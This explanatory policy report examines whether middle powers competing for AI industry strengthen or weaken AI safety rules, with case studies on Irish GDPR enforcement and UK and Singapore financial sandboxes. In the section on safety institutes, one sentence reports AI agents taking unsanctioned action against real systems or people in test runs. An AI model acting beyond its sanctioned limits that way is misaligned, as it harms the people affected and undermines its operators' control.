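# Do Middle Powers Seeking Standards Leadership Strengthen or Dilute AI Safety Rules?

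## Which countries are middle powers, and how they try to shape AI rules

In international relations, a middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers but has influence in trade or diplomacy. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term more narrowly, for countries other than the United States and China that try to influence the rules for the most capable AI models. Most of the companies that develop those models have their headquarters in those two countries. Common examples of middle powers are Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

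A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their main products are general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is a danger in every country where people can use it. Governments outside the United States and China therefore have good reason to want safety rules, but they have little direct power over the firms that would have to follow them.

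Many of these governments also want a share of the AI industry, and they compete for research offices, data centres and start-ups. Whether that competition weakens or strengthens their safety rules is disputed. One view is that a government courting AI companies will offer them light rules. Another is that a government that cannot lead in building models will try to lead in writing rules, which requires rules that other countries respect.

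### Definition and boundary cases

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer, meaning a developer of the most capable models, but has some control over how companies use models there through its market, regional influence or law-making. It cannot regulate at the point where a developer creates a model, but it has enough market size, expertise or diplomatic weight to influence the rules for the most capable models. Earlier writers used the term for the richest economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped wealth from the definition because a wealth test would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws contain some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

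Schwab and colleagues counted a country as hosting a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model by 30 July 2026, according to outside estimates. They took this threshold from a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold, so France and Canada count as middle powers. This result depends on estimates, and one large training run could change it. The fixed threshold also becomes less informative as the leading developers use more computing power, because a firm can pass it and still be well behind them.

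Google DeepMind makes the United Kingdom harder to classify. DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of its work on Google's Gemini models there, but it belongs to Alphabet, an American company that pays for the computing and sells the results. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom in their sample, and Alphabet's ownership of DeepMind is a fair reason to do so. Still, unlike most middle powers, Britain has a large part of a frontier developer on its own territory. A British law could apply to DeepMind's offices there, but Alphabet could move work out of them, so the British government has more to lose from a strict law than, say, the Swiss government does.

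The European Union (EU) is a bloc of 27 states that can pass laws none of them could enforce alone. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), instead reserves the term for countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Supporters of the CERRE project include Amazon and Microsoft. The EU fits the definition above, since it has a very large market and no frontier developer, but its size makes it a poor guide to what Singapore could achieve.

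### Standards, safety institutes and summits

Most middle powers have so far relied on soft law, meaning guidance, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty. According to CERRE, this is because they doubt they can control foreign developers, and putting pressure on smaller firms at home instead would handicap those firms against bigger foreign rivals. South Korea, which has passed a binding AI law, is an exception. Governments that hesitate to legislate have three other tools.

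The oldest of these is the technical standard, a published specification of how to do, test or document something. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract refers to it. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write the main international standards and run a joint subcommittee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution. These bodies nominate experts, many of them company employees, who draft the text in working groups. The participating countries then cast one vote each, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of them approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The drafting probably matters more than the ballot, though, and it favours whoever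 can pay staff to attend meetings for several years.

The EU works mainly through two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies vote in them too, including some from outside the EU, but larger countries' votes carry more weight. Members must adopt approved European standards and withdraw any national standards that conflict with them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can give a European standard legal force. It asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A firm may comply in another way, but it must then show that it has done so. Governments elsewhere can get a similar effect by writing a standard into regulations or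 purchasing contracts. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. A method that a country gets into an ISO standard may therefore appear in other countries' laws years later, and a vague or undemanding standard can spread the same way.

AI safety institutes are newer. These government bodies test advanced models and research their risks, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, or act outside its operators' control. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institutes in the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada test models by agreement with developers, who could refuse. Schwab and colleagues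 found that eleven of their twenty jurisdictions had set up such a body, and that only one, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on test results. It can demand information and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The others can publish their findings, advise ministers and talk to the developer. That may be very useful, since a government with no testers has to take a company's word for what its model can do, but the company still decides whether to change or withdraw the model.

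The summits began in 2023, when the British government invited other governments and leading AI companies to Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva. All five hosts are among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. A host chooses the summit's name, agenda and most of the guests, and its officials usually draft the declaration first. The host cannot make anyone sign, and the declarations are not binding. CERRE treats the names, which featured "safety" in 2023 and 2024, "action" in Paris in 2025 and "impact" in New Delhi in 2026, as a record of each year's priorities.

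### Why competition might weaken the rules

Regulatory competition means that governments adjust their rules to win businesses that can move from one place to another. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes the classic example, from American company law. A company could take its charter from any state and do business in all the others, so states relaxed their chartering requirements to earn the fees, and Delaware won the competition. Scholars took this "Delaware effect" as a model for what might happen between countries, a race to the bottom in which each government weakens its rules because the others do.

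The evidence on regulatory competition between countries is much less bleak than the theory. Vogel and Kagan reviewed a large body of research, most of it on environmental law, and found little support for a general race to the bottom. Strict environmental rules had hardly affected where firms located, partly because compliance was a modest share of their costs. Vogel and Kagan also drew on work by Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who argued that multinational firms drag rules down only when products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, rules differ sharply between countries, and firms can move at low cost without abandoning large investments. AI partly fits this description. A developer can serve customers in one country from computers in another, and researchers can relocate. A finished data centre cannot move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere.

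Governments may also weaken a rule, or never propose it, even if no firm leaves. Vogel and Kagan mention a "political drag effect", in which ministers hold back from protections that their citizens want because they fear losing business, even if the fear is unfounded. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of laws that were never written. AI companies have given ministers some reason to worry. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the EU's planned AI law to slow innovation and 16 per cent said they were considering halting AI development or moving operations abroad. Those are stated intentions from firms with an interest in a milder law.

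A firm that stays in a country may try to change the rules from inside. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use "regulatory capture" to mean industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare before public welfare. A country with one promising AI company is especially vulnerable to capture, because ministers may come to see the company's interests as the nation's. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Mistral as an example and write that it partially captured regulation in the EU.

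### Why competition might strengthen them

David Vogel's own theory runs the other way. He called it the California effect. Firms that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its standards. Having paid for that, they gain if their home government adopts the same standards, since they can then make one version of the product and their purely domestic rivals must bear the cost too. So exporters end up lobbying for stricter law at home, sometimes beside environmental groups. Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make this more likely:

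- the rule concerns the product and not the way a firm makes it;
- the strict market is large compared with the other country's;
- changing the rule costs little compared with the value of access to the strict market;
- the country's main export market has significantly stricter rules than its own.

Evidence from the car trade supports this. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* reports that developing countries' car exports to countries with stricter emission standards were associated with stricter standards in the exporting countries, as expected.

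The condition about products is a problem for AI safety. Buyers cannot tell steel made in a clean furnace from steel made in a dirty one, so a rule about furnaces gives foreign steelmakers no reason to change. Like the furnace rule, many AI safety measures concern the producer's practices, such as how a developer protects its model from theft, which tests it ran before release, or whether staff can halt a training run. Two chatbots may look alike to customers even if only one of the developers took any of these measures.

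A government can still make such measures a condition of sale. Vogel and Kagan describe two European attempts, drawing on research by Sebastiaan Princen. When Europe moved to ban fur from animals caught in leg traps, Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States tightened their policies. When it banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules and lost the export market. For the American side, the fur change would have been cheap and the beef change expensive. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will accept foreign rules about testing and paperwork, which cost little compared with training a model, and resist rules that could force them to delay a release or retrain a model.

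Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied similar reasoning to the EU and argued that it exports its regulations without treaties or other governments' cooperation. According to Columbia Law School's summary of the article, a company that wants to sell in the EU must decide whether to follow one set of standards everywhere or different standards in different markets. When running two versions costs more than running one, companies adopt the stricter version in all their markets. Apple moved its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. Scholars disagree about whether the same would happen with AI models.

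The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued that countries racing to develop AI also enter a "race to AI regulation", because the first to regulate may gain an advantage. The first country's companies learn to comply early. Foreign companies that sell there must comply too, and they then press their own governments for similar rules so that competitors at home carry the same burden. Countries that regulate later end up taking rules that someone else wrote. Writing on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, Smuha noted that the early entries in this race were soft law, such as the ethics guidelines that a European expert group and Japan issued in 2019, and that the stakes had since risen. A country could win this race with a weak law, because the advantage Smuha describes depends only on being first in a market that others want to enter.

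Smaller countries cannot rely on market size for influence, so the case for them to adopt strict rules rests on trust. Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain what a large AI model is doing, authority passes to whoever certifies and audits it. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's claims, but a technically able country on good terms with both could do some of that checking as long as both believe its results. Tran bases this argument on South Korea, Singapore and India. One of the three strategies Tran finds there is to delay commitments to keep options open, which leaves a government with no strict rules to offer other countries.

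*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that firms prefer well-regulated places because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Its evidence includes 80 per cent growth in European AI investment, but AI investment was booming in many places at the time, so the figure cannot show that rules attracted the money.

### Location-based and market-based rules

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a rule is location-based, applying to firms established in a country, or market-based, applying to firms that sell products there. A firm can escape a location-based rule by moving, but it can escape a market-based rule only by giving up those sales.

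Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 million a year, and moving to another country costs $6 million once. If the rule applies only to firms located in the country, the developer moves, saving $4 million in the first year and $10 million in each later year. The country loses the firm, and its residents may keep using the product without the rule's protection.

Suppose the rule is instead market-based and the firm earns 50 a year in that market. If it complies, it keeps 40. If it moves abroad but goes on selling there, it must still comply, so it pays 16 in the first year and keeps 34. If it stops selling there, it keeps nothing. The firm therefore complies wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act is designed this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the Act applies to providers inside and outside the EU and makes those outside appoint a representative within it, but argues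 that firms can still find ways around the Act. The result depends on the size of the market, because a firm that earns only 8 in a small country would rather leave that market than pay 10 to comply.

A firm's threat to withhold its product can change the outcome even where the market is large. On the numbers so far, the threat looks like a bluff, since leaving would cost the firm 40 a year. But the government also has to consider what the country would lose. Suppose the product is worth 80 a year to the country without the rule and 95 with it, because the rule prevents some harm. If the firm leaves, the country gets nothing. If the government sees at least a one-in-six chance of that, it does better on average by dropping the rule.

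The firm's threat to leave may also be real. Suppose it expects five other countries to copy the rule if it complies, each adding a cost of 10, and none to copy it if it leaves. Complying would then cost 60, 10 at home and 50 abroad, to protect earnings of 50, so the firm would do better to leave. The more a country is seen as a leader whose rules others follow, the more reason a developer has to fight those rules.

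Lancieri and colleagues treat the contest between governments and companies as a game in stages. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates it, and a company can eventually withdraw from the market. Meta and Apple have held some of their newest models back from European users and blamed unclear law. A company gives up less this way than by leaving, and it puts pressure on the same ministers.

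In a model with many countries, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and put up with some evasion. They may harmonise their rules, or one large market's rules may become everyone's, as Bradford describes. Or the world may split into separate national systems with separate products. The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), suggests that harmonisation might begin in clubs of countries with similar interests. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with selective cooperation, and they warn that rules could converge on whatever the companies want. Their model uses no data from actual markets, so it shows which outcomes are possible, but how likely each one is remains a matter of judgement.

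### Six questions for any AI safety rule

Frameworks, institutes and summits are easy to announce, so counting them cannot test either prediction. Six questions help to show whether a measure has substance.

1. Is the rule binding? The legal label is only a start: the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that has no statutory force, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.
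2. Does it reach the developer? Many rules fall on the hospital, bank or website that uses a model, and these can do little about abilities the developer built in.
3. Does it state what passing means? A duty to test "appropriately" or report "promptly" gives a firm no point at which it has clearly failed.
4. Who checks? In most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, the party that must do the testing is the one whose model or system is under test.
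5. What happens on failure? A fine, a ban on sales, bad publicity and nothing at all are very different answers.
6. Did any developer or other country change its conduct because of it? Developers adopt some safety practices for their own reasons, so the best evidence is a company doing what it had earlier declined to do, or a government copying the text.

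## Ireland and the enforcement of European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Organisations must have a legal ground for using personal data, tell people what they do with it, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Each member state has an independent authority to enforce the law, which in Ireland is the Data Protection Commission (DPC).

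The GDPR is several years older than any law on advanced AI, so there is more evidence about how governments enforce it. It also covers companies that EU countries compete to host. Ireland has attracted the European headquarters of many American technology companies, partly with a low corporate tax rate. As a result, a small country's regulator became responsible for overseeing much of what the world's largest online platforms do in Europe.

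### How one national authority becomes the lead

The GDPR's substantive rules apply to organisations established in the EU, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

However, when a company handles the data of people in several member states, the authority in the country of its "main establishment" leads enforcement. The main establishment is normally the place of the company's central administration in the EU, or another EU office if managers there decide how the company uses personal data. Lawyers call this system the one-stop shop. A company with no EU base cannot use it and has to deal with each national authority separately. Foreign companies therefore have a reason to set up an EU headquarters, and they have some freedom to choose where.

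Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, as Fortune (2024) reported when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into the company. The DPC is also the lead data protection authority for Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), TikTok, X, LinkedIn and Microsoft. People elsewhere in the EU can complain to their own authority, which passes the case to the DPC.

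According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the DPC investigates and then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If one of them makes a "relevant and reasoned objection", the DPC must either amend the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit. The EDPB's ruling binds the DPC. Other countries can therefore toughen an Irish decision, but they have little to object to until Ireland produces a draft.

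Some privacy rules fall outside this system, including national laws on cookies and marketing emails. France's data protection authority used such laws to fine Google €325 million in September 2025 over cookies and advertisements placed between users' emails. The European Data Protection Board's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* lists this as a national case. Google's choice of Dublin as its European base did not protect it, because France did not have to wait for an Irish draft decision.

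### Slow inquiries and a lenient draft

The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million on 21 September for the way it had collected, explained and kept data about users' locations. The DPC had opened the inquiry in February 2020, after complaints from consumer organisations dating from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020, more than six and a half years before the decision.

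Other cases have moved no faster. In 2018 a user asked Meta for a copy of information in its databases, and Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later.

At the end of 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 87 statutory inquiries, 53 of them cross-border, according to the law firm William Fry. It completed four large inquiries that year, and only one, into TikTok, concerned a multinational company. The other three concerned an Irish government department, a university and an education board.

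The DPC also handles individual complaints from across the EU. It received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Of these, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and six in a formal decision. The DPC issued reprimands in four of the six, found no infringement in the other two, and imposed no fines. An amicable resolution may well give the complainant what they wanted, but it does not establish whether the company broke the law or whether others have the same problem.

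The clearest sign of leniency comes from a case against WhatsApp over how it informed people about its use of their data. In December 2020 the DPC's draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected, according to Hunton Privacy Blog (2021). The EDPB then told the DPC to reassess and increase the fine, as the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records. The final fine was €225 million, more than four times the top of the range the DPC had proposed.

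The DPC and the EDPB also disagreed about how widely to investigate. In December 2022 the EDPB told the DPC to carry out new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were using especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religious belief. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB could not order a lead authority to investigate additional issues. The EU's General Court rejected the claim in January 2025. The question mattered to every lead authority, and a regulator can have good reasons to want control of its own workload, but in this case the DPC went to court to avoid an order to investigate Meta further.

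### Fines that companies have not paid

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public table of its penalties, shows that by 20 April 2026 the regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. A single €17 million fine on Meta made up most of the money collected, and most of the other payments came from Irish public bodies, banks and small organisations. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal, including WhatsApp's from 2021. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the total rose to about €4.5 billion after the Google decision, with still barely €20 million paid.

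Delay reduces the real cost of a fine. If a company pays €400 million ten years after breaking the rules and could have earned 5 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine costs it the same as paying about €246 million at the time of the breach. The company may also have kept the profits from the practice for several years, and competitors may have copied the practice.

The delay in payment comes from Irish law. The GDPR gives companies a right to challenge decisions in court, but the Irish parliament made fines payable only once a court has confirmed them. The DPC cannot collect a fine until any appeal ends, and even if the company does not appeal, the DPC must ask a court to confirm the fine.

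### The largest fines in Europe

Measured by the fines it has imposed, Ireland is the strictest enforcer in the EU. The law firm DLA Piper found that the DPC had issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines and that its total was almost four times that of France, in second place, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. These are the DPC's six largest fines, including the later one on Google:

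| Company | Fine | Date of decision | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | €1.2 billion | May 2023 | Transfers of data to the United States |
| TikTok | €530 million | April 2025 | Transfers of data to China |
| Meta (Instagram) | €405 million | September 2022 | Children's data |
| Google | €403 million | September 2026 | Location data |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | €390 million | December 2022 | Legal ground for personalised advertising |
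| TikTok | €345 million | September 2023 | Children's data |

These figures are weaker evidence of strictness than they look. The maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, and many of the companies with the largest turnovers have their EU base in Ireland, so any authority in Ireland's position would probably top the list. The WhatsApp case also shows that other countries were responsible for part of the total.

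Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies captured Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, a much stronger charge than slowness. They make this claim in one sentence and give no evidence for it there. The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do, even if Meta could put off paying.

The DPC's slowness with Irish public bodies also counts against the claim. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but the health service did not receive a draft decision until December 2025. No one has suggested that the DPC was protecting a foreign investor there. Too few staff, cautious procedure or both would explain the delays in this case and the Google case.

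### The regulator's explanation

The DPC said, when asked about the uncollected fines, that most of the cases were under appeal in the Irish courts and that it could not collect fines until a court had confirmed them, according to The Story, an Irish website on freedom of information. The fines it collects go to the Irish state, not to the DPC.

The state also sets the DPC's budget, which was €29.12 million in 2025. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of that year. Its fine on TikTok was about 18 times its 2025 budget. Funding rose by about €1 million in 2025, or less than 4 per cent, while new cases rose by 45 per cent to 16,160. The DPC says many people making complaints had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of the documents. It also had to answer 1,015 formal requests for assistance from other European regulators. The government has made some improvements, including enlarging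 the commission from one member to three.

Companies have also contested the DPC's decisions at almost every stage:

- LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024. A year later the court was still hearing argument about what kind of appeal the law allows, and whether LinkedIn could introduce new evidence.
- Meta persuaded the High Court to put one of its appeals on hold until an EU court had decided a different case. The DPC had to go to the Court of Appeal to get this reversed, which it did in May 2025.
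- TikTok asked the High Court to suspend the DPC's orders on transfers of data to China while it appealed. It argued that it would have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The court agreed in November 2025, on condition that TikTok gave its users more information about the transfers.

This litigation explains why companies have paid so little. It explains much less about the years before a first draft decision, when there is usually nothing to appeal. A small authority may take longer over its drafts if it expects a well-funded company to challenge every step, but the Irish government could give it more lawyers. Ministers who wanted to make things easier for companies could slow the DPC without instructing it to delay, by keeping its budget flat while its work grew.

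### AI training data

The DPC has also used the GDPR against AI developers, because companies train models on text and images that contain personal data. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into Google's development of its foundational AI model. In April 2025 it opened another into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models, and it was still gathering information from X at the end of that year.

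Informal pressure has worked much faster. In November 2026, X suspended training models on information collected by its AI agent, Grok Bot, after the DPC asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites a report by POLITICO. The DPC was concerned about information on third parties, who may not know that someone they write to uses an agent.

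On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had committed not to carry out plans to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages. The commitments followed a few weeks of contact, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The DPC told the companies that such training breaches the GDPR and said it would take further action if necessary.

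These two cases are the best examples of the DPC changing what AI developers do, and neither involved a fine. The companies were developing products they wanted to sell in Europe, so a warning at that stage threatened their plans, while a fine several years later would threaten only their money. The DPC also issued no formal decision that a company could challenge in court.

The disadvantage is that the public has to rely on promises. The DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms. It also knows that what companies tell it may be wrong. Throughout the DPC's inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China, the company said that it did not store European users' data on servers there. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some of the data had been stored there, and the DPC opened a second inquiry.

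### New rules on cross-border cases

The EU responded to the delays by adopting a regulation on procedure in November 2025. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases, or 12 months under a simpler procedure, according to the CADE Project's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Under the longest limit, 27 months, the DPC would have had to send other authorities a draft in the Google location case by about the middle of 2022.

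The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) sets deadlines, but a late decision remains valid. If the lead authority extends its deadline, other authorities can tell it that they see a need to act. If it then misses the extended deadline, the matter is presumed urgent, and they can take temporary measures in their own countries under the GDPR's urgency procedure. According to the regulation's preamble, companies should normally have to wait for the final decision before challenging a procedural step, which could discourage cases like Meta's challenge to a preliminary draft.

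As of late 2026, the regulation has not yet changed how the DPC works. According to the law firm Matheson, it came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027. The DPC's existing inquiries stay under the old procedure. The regulation also leaves the Irish rule on confirming fines unchanged, so future decisions may come sooner without companies paying sooner.

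### Adequacy decisions for Japan and South Korea

Outside the EU, the GDPR has had a more straightforward effect. It restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, so companies usually need special contracts or other safeguards to send data abroad unless the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the destination country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission can later suspend or withdraw the decision. An adequacy decision is valuable to a country whose companies handle a lot of European data, and its government can seek one by changing its own law.

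Japan obtained its EU adequacy decision in January 2019. Japanese law already provided many of the same protections as EU law, and the country's data protection authority filled gaps with supplementary rules that bind companies receiving data from the EU. The rules widened the definition of sensitive data and tightened the conditions for sending data to a third country. They did not apply to data that companies collected in Japan, so a company could owe its European customers more protection than its Japanese ones.

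South Korea had to change its oversight. Its data protection law was already strict, but ministries and other agencies held most of the enforcement powers, and the specialist Personal Information Protection Commission was comparatively weak. In 2020 the National Assembly made the commission an independent central agency and gave it the main powers. The EU adopted its adequacy decision in December 2021. Adequacy was only one motive for the change. Industry wanted companies to be able to use data for research and statistics without consent if they had replaced names and other direct identifiers, and the same package of laws allowed this.

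Both cases fit the conditions for upward pressure that Vogel and Kagan described, since the European market was large and the legal changes were a small burden compared with the benefit of easier access to European data. The EU's process for awarding adequacy also helped, because one institution in Brussels assessed each country against a known standard and could refuse. A Japanese or Korean minister could not obtain that access by offering companies a more lenient regulator.

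### Strict law with local enforcement

Ireland shows how competition can affect the enforcement of a law even when its text stays strict. No member state can weaken the GDPR alone, because changing it takes a vote of the EU's governments and Parliament. But each state decides how much money its data protection authority receives, which procedures the authority follows and how quickly the courts hear appeals. Ireland receives the jobs and much of the tax that come with a company's European headquarters, but it has about 1 per cent of the EU's population, so nearly all the people whom weak enforcement would harm live in other countries.

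This gives Ireland a motive, but the evidence does not show that ministers acted on it. The DPC is slow with Irish hospitals as well as American platforms, and companies' appeals account for most of the unpaid fines. The reason for the delays makes little difference to the person whose data Google kept too long. It matters more for the design of AI rules, because extra money can help an under-resourced regulator, while a captured one has to be replaced. For general-purpose AI models, the EU avoided relying on a lead national regulator by giving enforcement to its own AI Office.

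The text of the GDPR may become less strict. In 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws, including the GDPR, during a debate about whether regulation was holding back innovation.

On the six questions, the GDPR is stronger as a legal text than in practice. It is binding, and it applies directly to AI developers when they use personal data, although it was not written to deal with dangerous model capabilities. It only partly defines compliance, because regulators and courts must interpret duties such as fairness and "appropriate" security. The authority in the EU country where a company chooses to base itself checks compliance, and other authorities can object to its draft decisions. A company that does not comply faces a very large fine or an order to change, but in Ireland it can delay both for years by going to court. Conduct has still changed. AI companies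 dropped plans to train on private messages, and Japan and South Korea strengthened their rules or oversight.

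## Financial sandboxes in the United Kingdom and Singapore

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, announced the first one in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016. It designed the sandbox for fintechs, companies that use new technology to provide financial services.

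Governments advertise their sandboxes, whereas Ireland has never advertised slow enforcement of data protection law as a reason to invest there. Sandboxes therefore show more openly what a regulator offers when it competes for firms. Several governments are now adapting them for AI.

### How the British sandbox works

A firm applies online, describing its product, how it benefits customers and how the firm plans to test it. It must meet five criteria: the product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test it and need the regulator's help. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* counts potential harm to consumers, markets or the financial system against an application. Applicants also need customer safeguards and a testing plan with success criteria.

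FCA staff first check whether an application is eligible, normally within two to three weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Firms they turn away get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior officials then assesses the rest, which takes another 8 to 12 weeks. Each successful firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare.

Firms need authorisation or registration to carry out regulated financial business in the United Kingdom, unless an exemption applies. A new firm in the sandbox therefore applies for a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test. The test plan might limit the firm to a few hundred customers and cap how much each can invest. Testing normally lasts about six months, during which the firm reports to the FCA.

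The firm must send in a final report within three months of finishing its test. It can then apply to have the restrictions removed and become a fully authorised company. If the FCA refuses, the firm cannot offer the regulated service to the wider public.

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing their products, according to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox*. The FCA reported that 90 per cent of the firms that completed testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. This figure measures firms' intentions soon after the test, not how many were still trading a few years later or how their customers fared.

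Most firms surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance called authorisation daunting, according to Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox*. Many also had trouble during the test, including with finding customers.

### Which rules regulators relax

The FCA's main concession is restricted authorisation, which requires a firm to show only that it is ready for a small test, not a full launch. The FCA can also give a firm individual guidance and, within limits, waive or modify its own rules. Financial Reporter's *FCA reveals plans for 'regulatory sandbox'* described tools in the FCA's original plan to reassure already authorised firms that it would not take enforcement action later. The FCA cannot set aside an Act of Parliament, and customers can still claim compensation.

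Singapore's sandbox also dates from 2016. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its guidelines that November. Under the guidelines, MAS decides case by case which requirements to relax and for how long. It may relax requirements such as those on minimum capital, the make-up of the board and managers' experience, but it will not relax rules on customer confidentiality, the honesty of managers, the handling of customers' money or the prevention of money laundering. When the test ends, the firm must comply with all the rules or stop. In 2019 MAS added a faster version, Sandbox Express, for a few standard activities whose risks it already understood.

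Singapore is willing to relax requirements that mostly protect customers from weak or inexperienced firms, but it keeps those that protect them from dishonest ones. A sandbox firm may therefore be more likely to fail than an ordinary licensed firm, though the limit on its size reduces the harm a failure would cause.

More than 50 countries have since introduced sandboxes. The FCA chairs the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of over 90 regulators and other organisations that is developing tests in several countries at once, according to ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*.

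Some governments are open about wanting to impress investors with sandboxes. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* reports that when the British government announced new sandbox powers in May 2026, it said that schemes in Singapore and Canada had raised investor confidence. But sandboxes are easy to announce, and the number of countries that have them is a poor guide to how many firms those countries supervise in them, or how well.

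### What participating firms gained

The best evidence comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which uses data on the money British fintechs raised between early 2014 and mid-2019. By then the FCA had accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five rounds.

A simple comparison of firms inside and outside the sandbox would be misleading, because the FCA picks firms with new products and good plans, and investors would probably have funded many of them anyway. The economists instead compared firms that had already entered with firms that the FCA accepted in a later round. Both groups passed the same selection, so differences in firm quality should matter less.

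Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms in an early round raised an average of $1 million each in the period before entering the sandbox and $1.3 million in the period after. Over the same two periods, the average for firms that had not yet entered rose from $1 million to $1.15 million. The second group's increase reflects the general trend in fintech funding, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is the difference between the two increases, $150,000, or 15 per cent of the starting amount.

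The actual estimate was also about 15 per cent, or roughly $700,000 per firm, over the two years after entry. The result was almost the same when the economists compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that entry increased a firm's probability of raising any capital by 50 per cent and improved its chances of survival. Participating firms also patented more.

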